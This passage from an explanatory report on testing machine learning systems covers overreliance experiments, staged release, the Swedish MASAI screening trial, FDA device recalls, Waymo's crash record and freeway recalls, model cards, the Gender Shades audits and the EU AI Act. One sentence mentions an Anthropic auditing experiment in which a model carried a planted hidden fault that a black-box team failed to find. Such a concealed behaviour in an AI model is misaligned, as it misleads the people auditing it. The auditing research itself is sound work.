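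Whether such a change reduces risk depends on how much harm each mistake does. With the fuller display, participants rejected correct advice 7.2 fewer times per 100 decisions and followed wrong advice 2.0 more times. If following wrong advice does more than 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the fuller display increases the total harm, even though accuracy improves. For a used car, the two mistakes may do about the same harm. Following a sepsis model's wrong report of low risk could lead to a patient's death, while rejecting a correct one may only lead to an unnecessary blood test. The increase of 2.0 is uncertain, so this calculation shows only that explanations could do harm.

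The result also depends on the AI's accuracy. If participants behaved the same way with an AI that was right only 40% of the time, the fuller display would lower their accuracy by about one percentage point. An explanation that seems helpful while a model works well could therefore become harmful after a distribution shift, when catching mistakes matters most.

### How to test for overreliance

A questionnaire about trust can't show whether an explanation reduces overreliance. In the 2024 dermatology study, trust rose while accuracy barely changed, and clinicians trusted the AI's uncertain predictions as much as its confident ones, even when the display told them which were which. Overall accuracy isn't enough either, because it mixes the benefit of accepting good advice with the harm of accepting bad advice. A developer who wants to know whether explanations help people catch errors should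 measure how often they follow wrong advice, in an experiment like this:

1. **Collect cases with known answers.** Include mistakes that the model really made on external data, because invented mistakes may be easier to spot. Add some of the most dangerous ones. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians assessed six simulated sepsis patients, and other doctors had checked beforehand which of the AI's recommendations were unsafe.
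2. **Keep most of the advice correct.** If half of it is wrong, participants will become suspicious and catch more mistakes than they would in ordinary work.
3. **Have some participants work without AI.** If 20% of doctors miss a particular cancer on their own and 55% miss it after the model has wrongly cleared the patient, the advice accounts for 35 points and not for all 55.
4. **Assign explanations at random.** Give both groups identical advice, so that only the explanation differs. If everyone uses both versions, use different cases for each and vary the order.
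5. **Record all four outcomes.** The main result is the share of wrong advice that people follow. Report the share of correct advice that they reject beside it, because a warning to distrust the AI would reduce the first and increase the second.
6. **Include faulty explanations.** *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the reasons for an insulin dose without telling the doctors. If people accept advice as readily with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they are not using the content of the explanation.
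7. **Weigh the mistakes by harm.** Decide before the experiment how much worse it is to follow wrong advice than to reject correct advice, and compare the total harm in the two groups.

The number of participants needed depends on how much wrong advice each one sees. Suppose people follow 60% of wrong advice without explanations, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. At the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about 385 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If each participant sees 16 cases and the advice is wrong in four of them, that means about 97 people per group, or about 125 if each person's decisions have a correlation of 0.1. If the advice is wrong in only one case out of 16, as it might be with a good model, the study needs 385 people per group. Recruiting that many specialists is difficult, so a developer may be tempted to include more wrong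 advice than is realistic, which would make participants more suspicious.

The developer could add a third group that receives explanations and learns the right answer after each case. This would test the idea from Berger and colleagues directly, especially if the developer compares the first half of the session with the second. If people reject more wrong advice only when they get feedback, the explanations should come with training on cases that have known answers. If explanations don't reduce overreliance even with feedback, the developer can keep them for debugging and show users only the advice.

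## Trials, staged release and records from use

An experiment with written cases can show that nurses follow a model's wrong advice, but not how many patients lose their sight because of it. Only real use can show that, and by then the mistakes hurt people. Developers therefore introduce a system in steps that expose more and more people, and a careful developer decides beforehand which results would stop it. For the eye-screening model, the steps might look like this:

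| Step | What it can detect | Reasons to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the model scores photographs, but nobody sees the scores | Faulty links to cameras and records, unfamiliar patients, too many referrals | It misses more disease than the clinic's present process |
| Limited release: a few clinics use the scores, and a specialist checks every patient | Nurses misreading or ignoring the advice, delays | A dangerous mistake that nobody can explain |
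| Randomised trial: chance decides which patients the model screens | Whether patients do better or worse | More harm than a limit set before the trial |
| Wider release | Rare failures, differences between clinics | One clinic's results are much worse than the trial's |
| Drift monitoring | Decline after a new camera or an update | Errors rise above an alarm level |
| Withdrawal | Whether the clinics can still work without the model | They resume only after somebody has tested the repair |

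### Silent running

During silent running, the clinic works as before and later compares the model's stored scores with the specialists' diagnoses. If the clinic's software shrinks photographs before passing them to the model, a test on the original files would miss this fault, but silent running could reveal it within days. A hospital can also use this period to choose an alert threshold. The two hospitals that needed thresholds of 14 and 37 for the same sepsis model could each have found theirs this way before nurses received any alarms.

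Staff don't see the model's scores during silent running, so it can't show whether they will rely on the model too much. It also can't reveal disease that both the model and the current process miss, unless a specialist checks a random sample of the patients both have cleared.

Software for a driverless car can run without controlling the car while a person drives, so that engineers can compare its decisions with the driver's. But if the software would have changed lanes and the driver didn't, the recording shows only how others reacted to a car that stayed in its lane. To see what happens when the software's decision is carried out, engineers need a simulator, or a car that the software drives with a person ready to take over. That person may not react in time, as the Uber crash showed.

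### Limited release

Software companies often send a small share of requests, perhaps 1%, to a new version and compare the results with those of the old one. If the requests are assigned at random, this is a small randomised experiment. It works well for frequent, quickly visible faults but often misses rare ones. If a fault harms 1 patient in 2,000, a release to 500 patients has a 78% chance of producing no cases. The first users also tend to be keen and well staffed, so their results may be better than those of later users.

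Waymo expanded place by place. It tries its cars on a closed course and then tests them in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its driverless mileage grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024 in Phoenix, and from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024 in San Francisco. Public freeway rides began only in November 2025 (Knutsson, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). Freeways present new operating conditions, so years of experience on city streets are only weak evidence of how the cars will behave there.

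### A randomised trial in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial is a good model of how to test outcomes. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women who came for breast screening in 2021 and 2022 to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

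Screening with the program found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group. It needed 44% fewer readings and caused hardly any more false alarms. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily better for patients, because some tumours would never have made them ill, and a program could find many of these while missing dangerous ones.

The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening but before the next one is due. Counting them took two more years. There were 82 in the group screened with the program and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The researchers had decided beforehand that the new procedure would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so it passed. The new procedure is thus unlikely to lead to many more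 interval cancers, though the result doesn't prove that it leads to fewer.

The trial tested one program in one part of Sweden and did not measure deaths, which would take far longer. It also tested the procedure as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the marks on the images from that of a second reading for the images with the highest scores. But because the trial assigned women to the procedures at random, differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the large gap in cancers found.

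Assigning individual patients works for mammograms because radiologists read each one separately. It works less well for a sepsis alert, because a nurse who has learned from the alerts may also start treating patients in the comparison group differently, which would hide part of the effect. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole wards or hospitals, but they then need many of them. With only four hospitals, even 10,000 patients may not be enough to separate the alert's effect from differences between the hospitals. Researchers can also introduce the alert at every hospital in random order and use the hospitals still waiting as the comparison group.

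### Medical devices without outcome trials

Few medical devices that use machine learning go through a trial like this. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for every such device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 5, 2025:

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
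| Cleared | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

A prospective trial is one that researchers plan before collecting the data. Lunde blames the low numbers partly on the cost and difficulty of running trials in several hospitals, and partly on a clearance route that relies on comparing a new device with one already on the market. A developer that can get clearance without an outcome trial has little commercial reason to run one.

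The count may miss trials that never name the device or that appear in other registries. Not every device needs an outcome trial. If a program only measures a tumour's volume, checking its measurements may be enough. A device without a trial isn't necessarily harmful. But when a device changes who gets treated, measures of accuracy don't show whether patients benefit, and neither did the 338 cancers found in Sweden.

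*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined the link between missing clinical validation and recalls in 950 devices that the FDA had cleared by November 2024. Sixty of these devices had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and the recalls mainly involved devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

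The study gives good reason to suspect that skipping validation lets faults through, but it can't show how many recalls validation would have prevented. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls, or roughly eight times as many recalls per device as other makers. These companies may validate less because investors want an early launch. They may also sell more copies, so that more users run into each fault. Some kinds of device are both harder to validate and more likely to go wrong. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault and acting on it, so a company that never checks its product could have no recalls.

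### Drift monitoring and withdrawal

After release, a developer can monitor a model's inputs, outputs and accuracy. Changes in the inputs, such as darker photographs, show up immediately but may not matter. Changes in the outputs, such as a jump in referrals, also show up quickly but may reflect a real change in the patients. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the outputs with correct answers, which arrive late and cost money to obtain.

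Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the eye model normally gets 3% of photographs wrong, and a specialist checks 200 random photographs a month. The clinic expects six errors a month and sets the alarm to go off at 12. If the true error rate doubles to 6%, the alarm has a 54% chance of going off in any one month and a 90% chance within three. If the error rate stays at 3%, the alarm will still go off at least once in about one year out of five. A lower alarm level would catch the decline sooner but cause more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how much harm three months of extra errors would do.

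A successful model can also appear to drift. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat patients early, some of those patients never develop sepsis, and their alerts look like false alarms in the records. A model retrained on those records would learn that such patients are at low risk, much as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective. A hospital could withhold alerts for a small random group of patients for comparison, but that is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts save lives.

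When monitoring finds a problem, someone must be allowed to act on it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has a contract to help the FDA develop a way to evaluate these devices in real use. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, advises hospitals to decide, before introducing a tool, who has the authority to intervene, including by overriding it for one patient, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back.

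Withdrawing a model also requires people who can do the work without it. If a screening service used the Swedish procedure to cut its readings by 44%, and reduced its staff to match, it would need almost 80% more readings than its remaining staff had been doing from the day it switched the program off.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars have the largest record from use. No randomised trial supports it, although a taxi company could in principle let chance decide whether a driverless or a human-driven car serves each trip. Instead, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver:

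| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. The count is small, but even the top of its 95% interval, about nine crashes, would be only 0.03 per million miles. Chance therefore can't explain the gap, so any error in the result must come from the comparison with the benchmark.

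Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require and human drivers' crashes from police records. It excludes freeways from the benchmark and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. People don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo also raises the human rate for injuries of any kind. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

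To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo must also count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's figures count how often one of its cars is in a crash. Comparing them with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is, because the average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles.

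The benchmark still doesn't adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. It also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it shows how people actually drive rather than how well a sober person in a new car could. Waymo addresses the age of the cars by citing a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, in which Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

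The pattern across crash types has held as the mileage has grown. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections after 56.7 million miles. The reduction is still 96% after 271.3 million miles. It is smallest for rear-end collisions (48%), where the other driver is often the one who failed to stop.

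Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough to make one meaningful. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be enough if a fleet had no deaths, but measuring a death rate takes billions of miles. As indirect evidence, Waymo recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results depend on how realistic the simulation was.

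### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, checked the record by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024. For each one they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This deals with the reporting problem from the other side: instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total, it removes trivial ones from Waymo's. They kept 22% of the crashes. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles:

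| | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 31 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 6 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 2 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | 64 |

Austin's figure is almost meaningless because it is based on only two crashes. San Francisco's is more informative because it is based on 25, though the true rate could still be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.3. Waymo was therefore probably better than human drivers there, but perhaps only slightly.

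An average over several cities can mislead if the two groups drive in different places, and most of Waymo's miles in the study were in Phoenix. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives about 3.8 instead of 4.06, so the adjustment makes little difference here.

The choice of benchmark matters far more in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use. The two figures also cover different periods. Waymo does much better than human drivers under either benchmark, with 76% fewer injury crashes by the IIHS figures and 90% fewer by its own. But anyone who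 quotes a percentage should say which human drivers it refers to.

Judging crashes from short, partly censored descriptions is subjective. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they counted doubtful ones against Waymo. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them for 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16% of the rest.

Of the 64 cars, 31 were empty, which lowers the number of injuries. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, since an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with airbag deployments.

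Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new cities or other companies. Other companies can't be compared because only Waymo publishes its mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo issued a series of recalls while the crash figures stayed good. A recall of its cars usually means new software or tighter limits on where they may drive.

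On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, the car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. A test that scored only detection would have counted this as a success, even though the system responded wrongly to what it detected. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It later recalled all 3,791 cars. This is a good example of monitoring, since one incident with an empty car led Waymo to restrict where and when its whole fleet could drive.

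Closed freeway lanes proved harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to the end of June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, report the later ones:

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or work zones | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved its handling of closures |
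| May 18 | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area, between traffic cones | Freeway driving restricted again |
| June 16 to 29 | | A recall, with new software for 3,871 cars. Freeway driving resumed from June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | An update on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes |
| November 9 | 3 | California banned Waymo from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide |

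Waymo filed another recall, covering 4,488 cars, on November 19 and still had no final remedy by the end of the month. It reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven entries in October and November.

The good overall record gave little information about this problem. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, as do those of Teoh and colleagues, so neither comparison tests how the cars drive there. Crash rates also leave out cars that enter a work zone without hitting anyone. For a new road type, developers need to count dangerous events that end without harm, because workers may die before crashes are frequent enough to measure.

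The entries also came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 happening on three days. All of Waymo's cars run closely related software, so if one car mishandles a closure, every car that arrives after it may do the same. Human drivers seldom all make the same mistake. A fleet needs a rule that one car's entry closes that stretch of road to the others within minutes.

Entries occurred on three of the 38 days from April 11 to May 18. At that rate, Waymo would have needed about 38 days of similar freeway driving without an entry to be 95% confident that entries had become any rarer after the June repair. It began returning to freeways nine days after the first cars got the new software, so the decision must have rested mainly on simulations, closed-course tests and engineering judgement. Only driving on real roads could provide the missing evidence, but returning in just one city, with staff watching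 every known closure, would have put fewer workers at risk.

The same thing may have happened with school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on while its lights were still flashing. The fault was present from a software release on August 20, 2025 until another on November 5. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the repair had failed, because most of the known violations came after Waymo said the repair was installed.

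Pooled records can hide a bad release, and Waymo's comparison combines all software versions. Suppose one version drives 10 million miles and doubles the rate of every kind of crash. The expected number of serious-injury crashes rises from 0.1 to 0.2, too small a change to notice. Expected crashes with any injury rise from about 7 to 13, which a reviewer would probably notice, but only by looking at that version separately.

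### What testing can take credit for

Waymo's crash rate depends on more than testing. Its cars have many sensors, keep to the speed limit, never drive drunk and can ask remote staff for help, and Waymo chooses where and in what weather they operate. The company also evaluates each new software version against set criteria before release. Nobody has compared two fleets that differ only in how thoroughly their developers tested them, so the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is evidence for the whole system, and we can't tell how much each part contributed.

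Testing and monitoring deserve credit when someone finds and removes a fault and it does not return. The flood restriction is a plausible example, though floods on fast roads are so rare that a few months without an incident would prove little. The June freeway repair does not qualify because the entries resumed. The nationwide pause prevents further entries while it lasts, but its effect on injuries is uncertain. Some passengers will travel the same freeways with human drivers instead, and no published comparison shows whether human drivers or the automated cars are safer there.

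The comparison group in the Swedish trial lets researchers attribute the results to a specific change in procedure. A carmaker could come closer to this kind of evidence by installing an update in a random half of its fleet first and comparing how often each half enters closed lanes or passes stopped school buses. Both halves would drive on the same roads and in the same weather during the same weeks, so a difference larger than chance would be due to the update.

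## Documentation, disclosure and outside audit

Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other companies' driverless cars. Buyers of other machine learning systems have a similar problem unless the developer discloses how it built and tested the system and where it found that the system fails, a practice called development transparency.

Besides prompting developers to repair faults, disclosure can help a buyer, such as a clinic, reject an unsuitable model.

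### What developers can disclose

| Form of disclosure | What it covers | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where a dataset came from, whom it includes and how people labelled it | Sepsis labels based on billing codes |
| Model card | One trained model, with its intended use, test results and known limits | No tests on a clinic's type of camera |
| System card | The whole product, including filters, tools and human checks | A car that waits a second before braking |
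| Test report | Each test, with the number of cases and failures | A fog test that included only 22 people |
| Incident report | A failure in use, its cause and the repair | Cars that detect a flood and drive on |
| Access for auditors | Whatever outsiders need to run their own tests | A fault that the developer missed or left out |

Datasheets come from electronics, where manufacturers list the voltages and temperatures a component can withstand. Timnit Gebru and colleagues adapted the idea to training data in 2018, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards soon afterwards.

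Some auditors can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. This access is enough to measure error rates but may not be enough to find a hidden fault. In the Anthropic experiment with a planted fault, the only team that failed to find it was limited to this kind of access.

### A model card, field by field

Suppose the company that sells the eye-screening model publishes this card (the entries are invented):

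| Field | Entry | What a clinic can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, March 2026 | Whether the results apply to the model on sale |
| Intended use | Adults with diabetes; cameras A, B and C | Nobody has tested the model on camera D |
| Excluded uses | Children | Which patients need a different examination |
| Design | Neural network, 25 million parameters | Almost nothing about its mistakes |
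| Training data | 80,000 photographs from 12 city clinics | Whether the clinic's own patients are very different |
| Labels | Two specialists graded each photograph | Whether "disease" means the same as it does at the clinic |
| External test | Missed 12 of 240 cases; wrongly referred 188 of 3,760 healthy patients | How many misses and needless referrals to expect |
| Results by camera | A and B: missed 6 of 210 cases. C: missed 6 of 30 | Camera C may be a problem |
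| Threshold | Refers patients who score above 0.3 | Whether the results still hold after a change of setting |
| Known failures | Misses disease in dark photographs | Which "no disease" results to check |
| Fallback | Declines to grade 8% of photographs | How many photographs specialists must read |
| Incidents | Version 3.1 sometimes mixed up left and right eyes | Which faults to test for again |

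A clinic that uses only camera C screens 10,000 patients a year, of whom 800 have the disease. It would expect to miss 40 cases based on the overall miss rate of 5%, but 160 based on the result for camera C. That result is based on only 30 cases, so the true number could be from about 60 to 310, but even 60 is well above 40. The clinic should choose another model or first test this one on its own photographs.

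A card with only the overall miss rate would not have shown this problem. The label field is just as important. If hospitals had known that Epic dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, they could have predicted that many alerts would come too late to help.

### How much developers disclose

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. Fewer than half of the models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers often left out the sections that would help a buyer most:

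| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Only 27% of the limitations sections discussed limits of the model itself, so about 1 card in 20 did. Liang and colleagues identified sections by keywords, so they may have missed some sections. In a newer sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% but out-of-scope uses in only about 60%. The sample is too small and too different from the earlier one to show a trend.

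Large companies also leave out a great deal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their data sources. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so buyers can't judge how much the overlap has raised the models' test scores.

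Changes in method explain part of this rise and fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on about 17 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. But some developers did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it had used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

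Medical devices are no better documented, at least in public. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023:

| Information | Missing from |
|---|---|
| Demographics of the people in the study | 95.5% |
| Results for separate groups, such as women or older people | 91.3% |
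| Number of study sites | 81.6% |
| Sensitivity (the share of cases the device catches) | 76.0% |
| Sample size | 53.3% |
| Study design | 46.7% |

Manufacturers may have given the FDA more than the summaries show, but a hospital choosing a device can't see the extra information. Results for separate groups became more common after 2021 (19.3% of devices, up from 2.5%), while results of safety assessments became rarer (13.4%, down from 36.8%). Fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

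### Whether disclosure reduces failures

The best evidence comes from an outside audit called Gender Shades. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of members of parliament balanced by sex and skin tone. The programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

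In August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The gap in this table is the difference in error rate between each program's worst and best group, in percentage points:

| | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
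| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos (not named) | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 |
| Amazon (not named) | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the results. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The companies didn't have the test photographs, so they couldn't train on them.

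Nobody had tested Kairos and Amazon in 2017, so the comparison can't show that they improved more slowly. The named companies might also have improved without the audit. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, so the audit probably at least sped up the repairs.

A public audit may have only a narrow benefit, because companies may fix what it measures and neglect the rest. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's programs had their smallest differences between groups on gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested both.

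Outside testing can also lead a company to withdraw a system. Twitter once used a model to crop pictures automatically. After independent researchers and Twitter's own team found that it favoured white faces, the company stopped using it for most previews, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025).

In both cases, outsiders ran their own tests and published the results. There is much less evidence that a developer's own documents reduce failures. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared those models with 92 similar ones. Downloads rose moderately, but the study didn't measure whether people chose more suitable models or had fewer failures. A better experiment would give a detailed card to a random half of buyers and count how often buyers in each group chose a model that worked badly on their own data.

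Studies of medical devices come closer to measuring failures. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None carried out | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |

Devices with no information had about the same recall rate as those without a study, so a hospital has some reason to treat a blank field as a warning. But after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as whether a device included hardware, missing information was associated with an estimated recall rate only 39% higher (95% interval from 16% lower to 252% higher). Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found a clearer link in the recall study described in the previous section. Devices without reported validation had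 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

Neither study can separate the benefit of disclosing a test from the benefit of running it. More recalls don't necessarily mean more harm, because manufacturers also use recalls to repair faults. Manufacturers recalled 8 of the 16 devices with problem reports in both the American and the European data, compared with 22 of the 826 devices with none. The reports may have prompted some of the recalls, which is how incident reporting should work, but nobody has shown that they led to fewer injuries.

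### Objections to disclosure

Critics often object that documentation becomes box-ticking. On Hugging Face, model-building software had automatically written about 85% of the environmental impact sections. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as that the model was not meant for production. Such disclaimers may protect the developer, but they don't help a clinic predict the model's mistakes. An entry such as "missed 6 of 30 cases" helps the clinic do that, and an auditor can check it.

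Developers can also report selectively. After the Gender Shades audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with a confidence score above 99%. A model card should therefore state what share of cases the developer left out.

Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold source code or a whole training set, but a competitor would learn little about how to build the eye-screening model from its miss rate on camera C. IBM's score of 95 also shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM mainly serves other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. Auditors can examine trade secrets confidentially, but the public then has to trust their judgement.

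Publishing a weakness can also help attackers, so security researchers usually tell the company first and publish later. Buolamwini and Gebru did the same, giving the companies 52 days' notice. IBM was the fastest to release a new version, taking 66 days, and the other two companies took about 190. If attackers could exploit a fault, auditors may need to wait longer or withhold details until the repair is ready.

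### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest set of duties. Developers of high-risk systems must test them against measures chosen beforehand, make them suitably accurate and robust, keep technical documentation and tell users about known limits. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the part the system played. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists these dates:

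| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products that already have EU safety rules |

The last two dates are later than originally planned, partly because the technical standards are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others appear, developers have little official guidance on how much accuracy or robustness is enough.

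*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the dates, also changed some of the duties. Smaller companies may use a simplified documentation form. If one company turns another's system into a high-risk one, the original developer must tell that company about known limitations and failure modes, unless it had ruled out such a change. The EU's AI Office receives reports of serious incidents with the high-risk systems it supervises, and it may appoint outside auditors. Much of this information goes to authorities, so a buyer may never see it.

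Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic. Detailed documentation costs money, especially if the developer has to run new tests to complete it. Whether the benefit is worth the cost is still unknown, because the main duties don't apply yet.

In the United States, federal rules require companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not the miles their cars drive. Suppose one company reports 10 crashes and another reports 40. If the first drove 1 million miles and the second 20 million, the first has five times the crash rate, but the reports alone make it look safer. Requiring monthly mileage for each city and software version would solve this problem and make a bad release easier to spot.

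Six American companies have also made voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by December 31. They face no penalty for missing that deadline, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January 2027 (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

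Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit pays them and can replace them. Outside audits are more likely to lower risk if auditors can choose their own tests and publish the results without the company's permission. Buolamwini and Gebru could do both because they used the programs they tested as ordinary customers. Auditors of large language models will probably need deeper access, including to training data and records of past failures, and only the companies can provide it.

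## Combining the measures in a safety case

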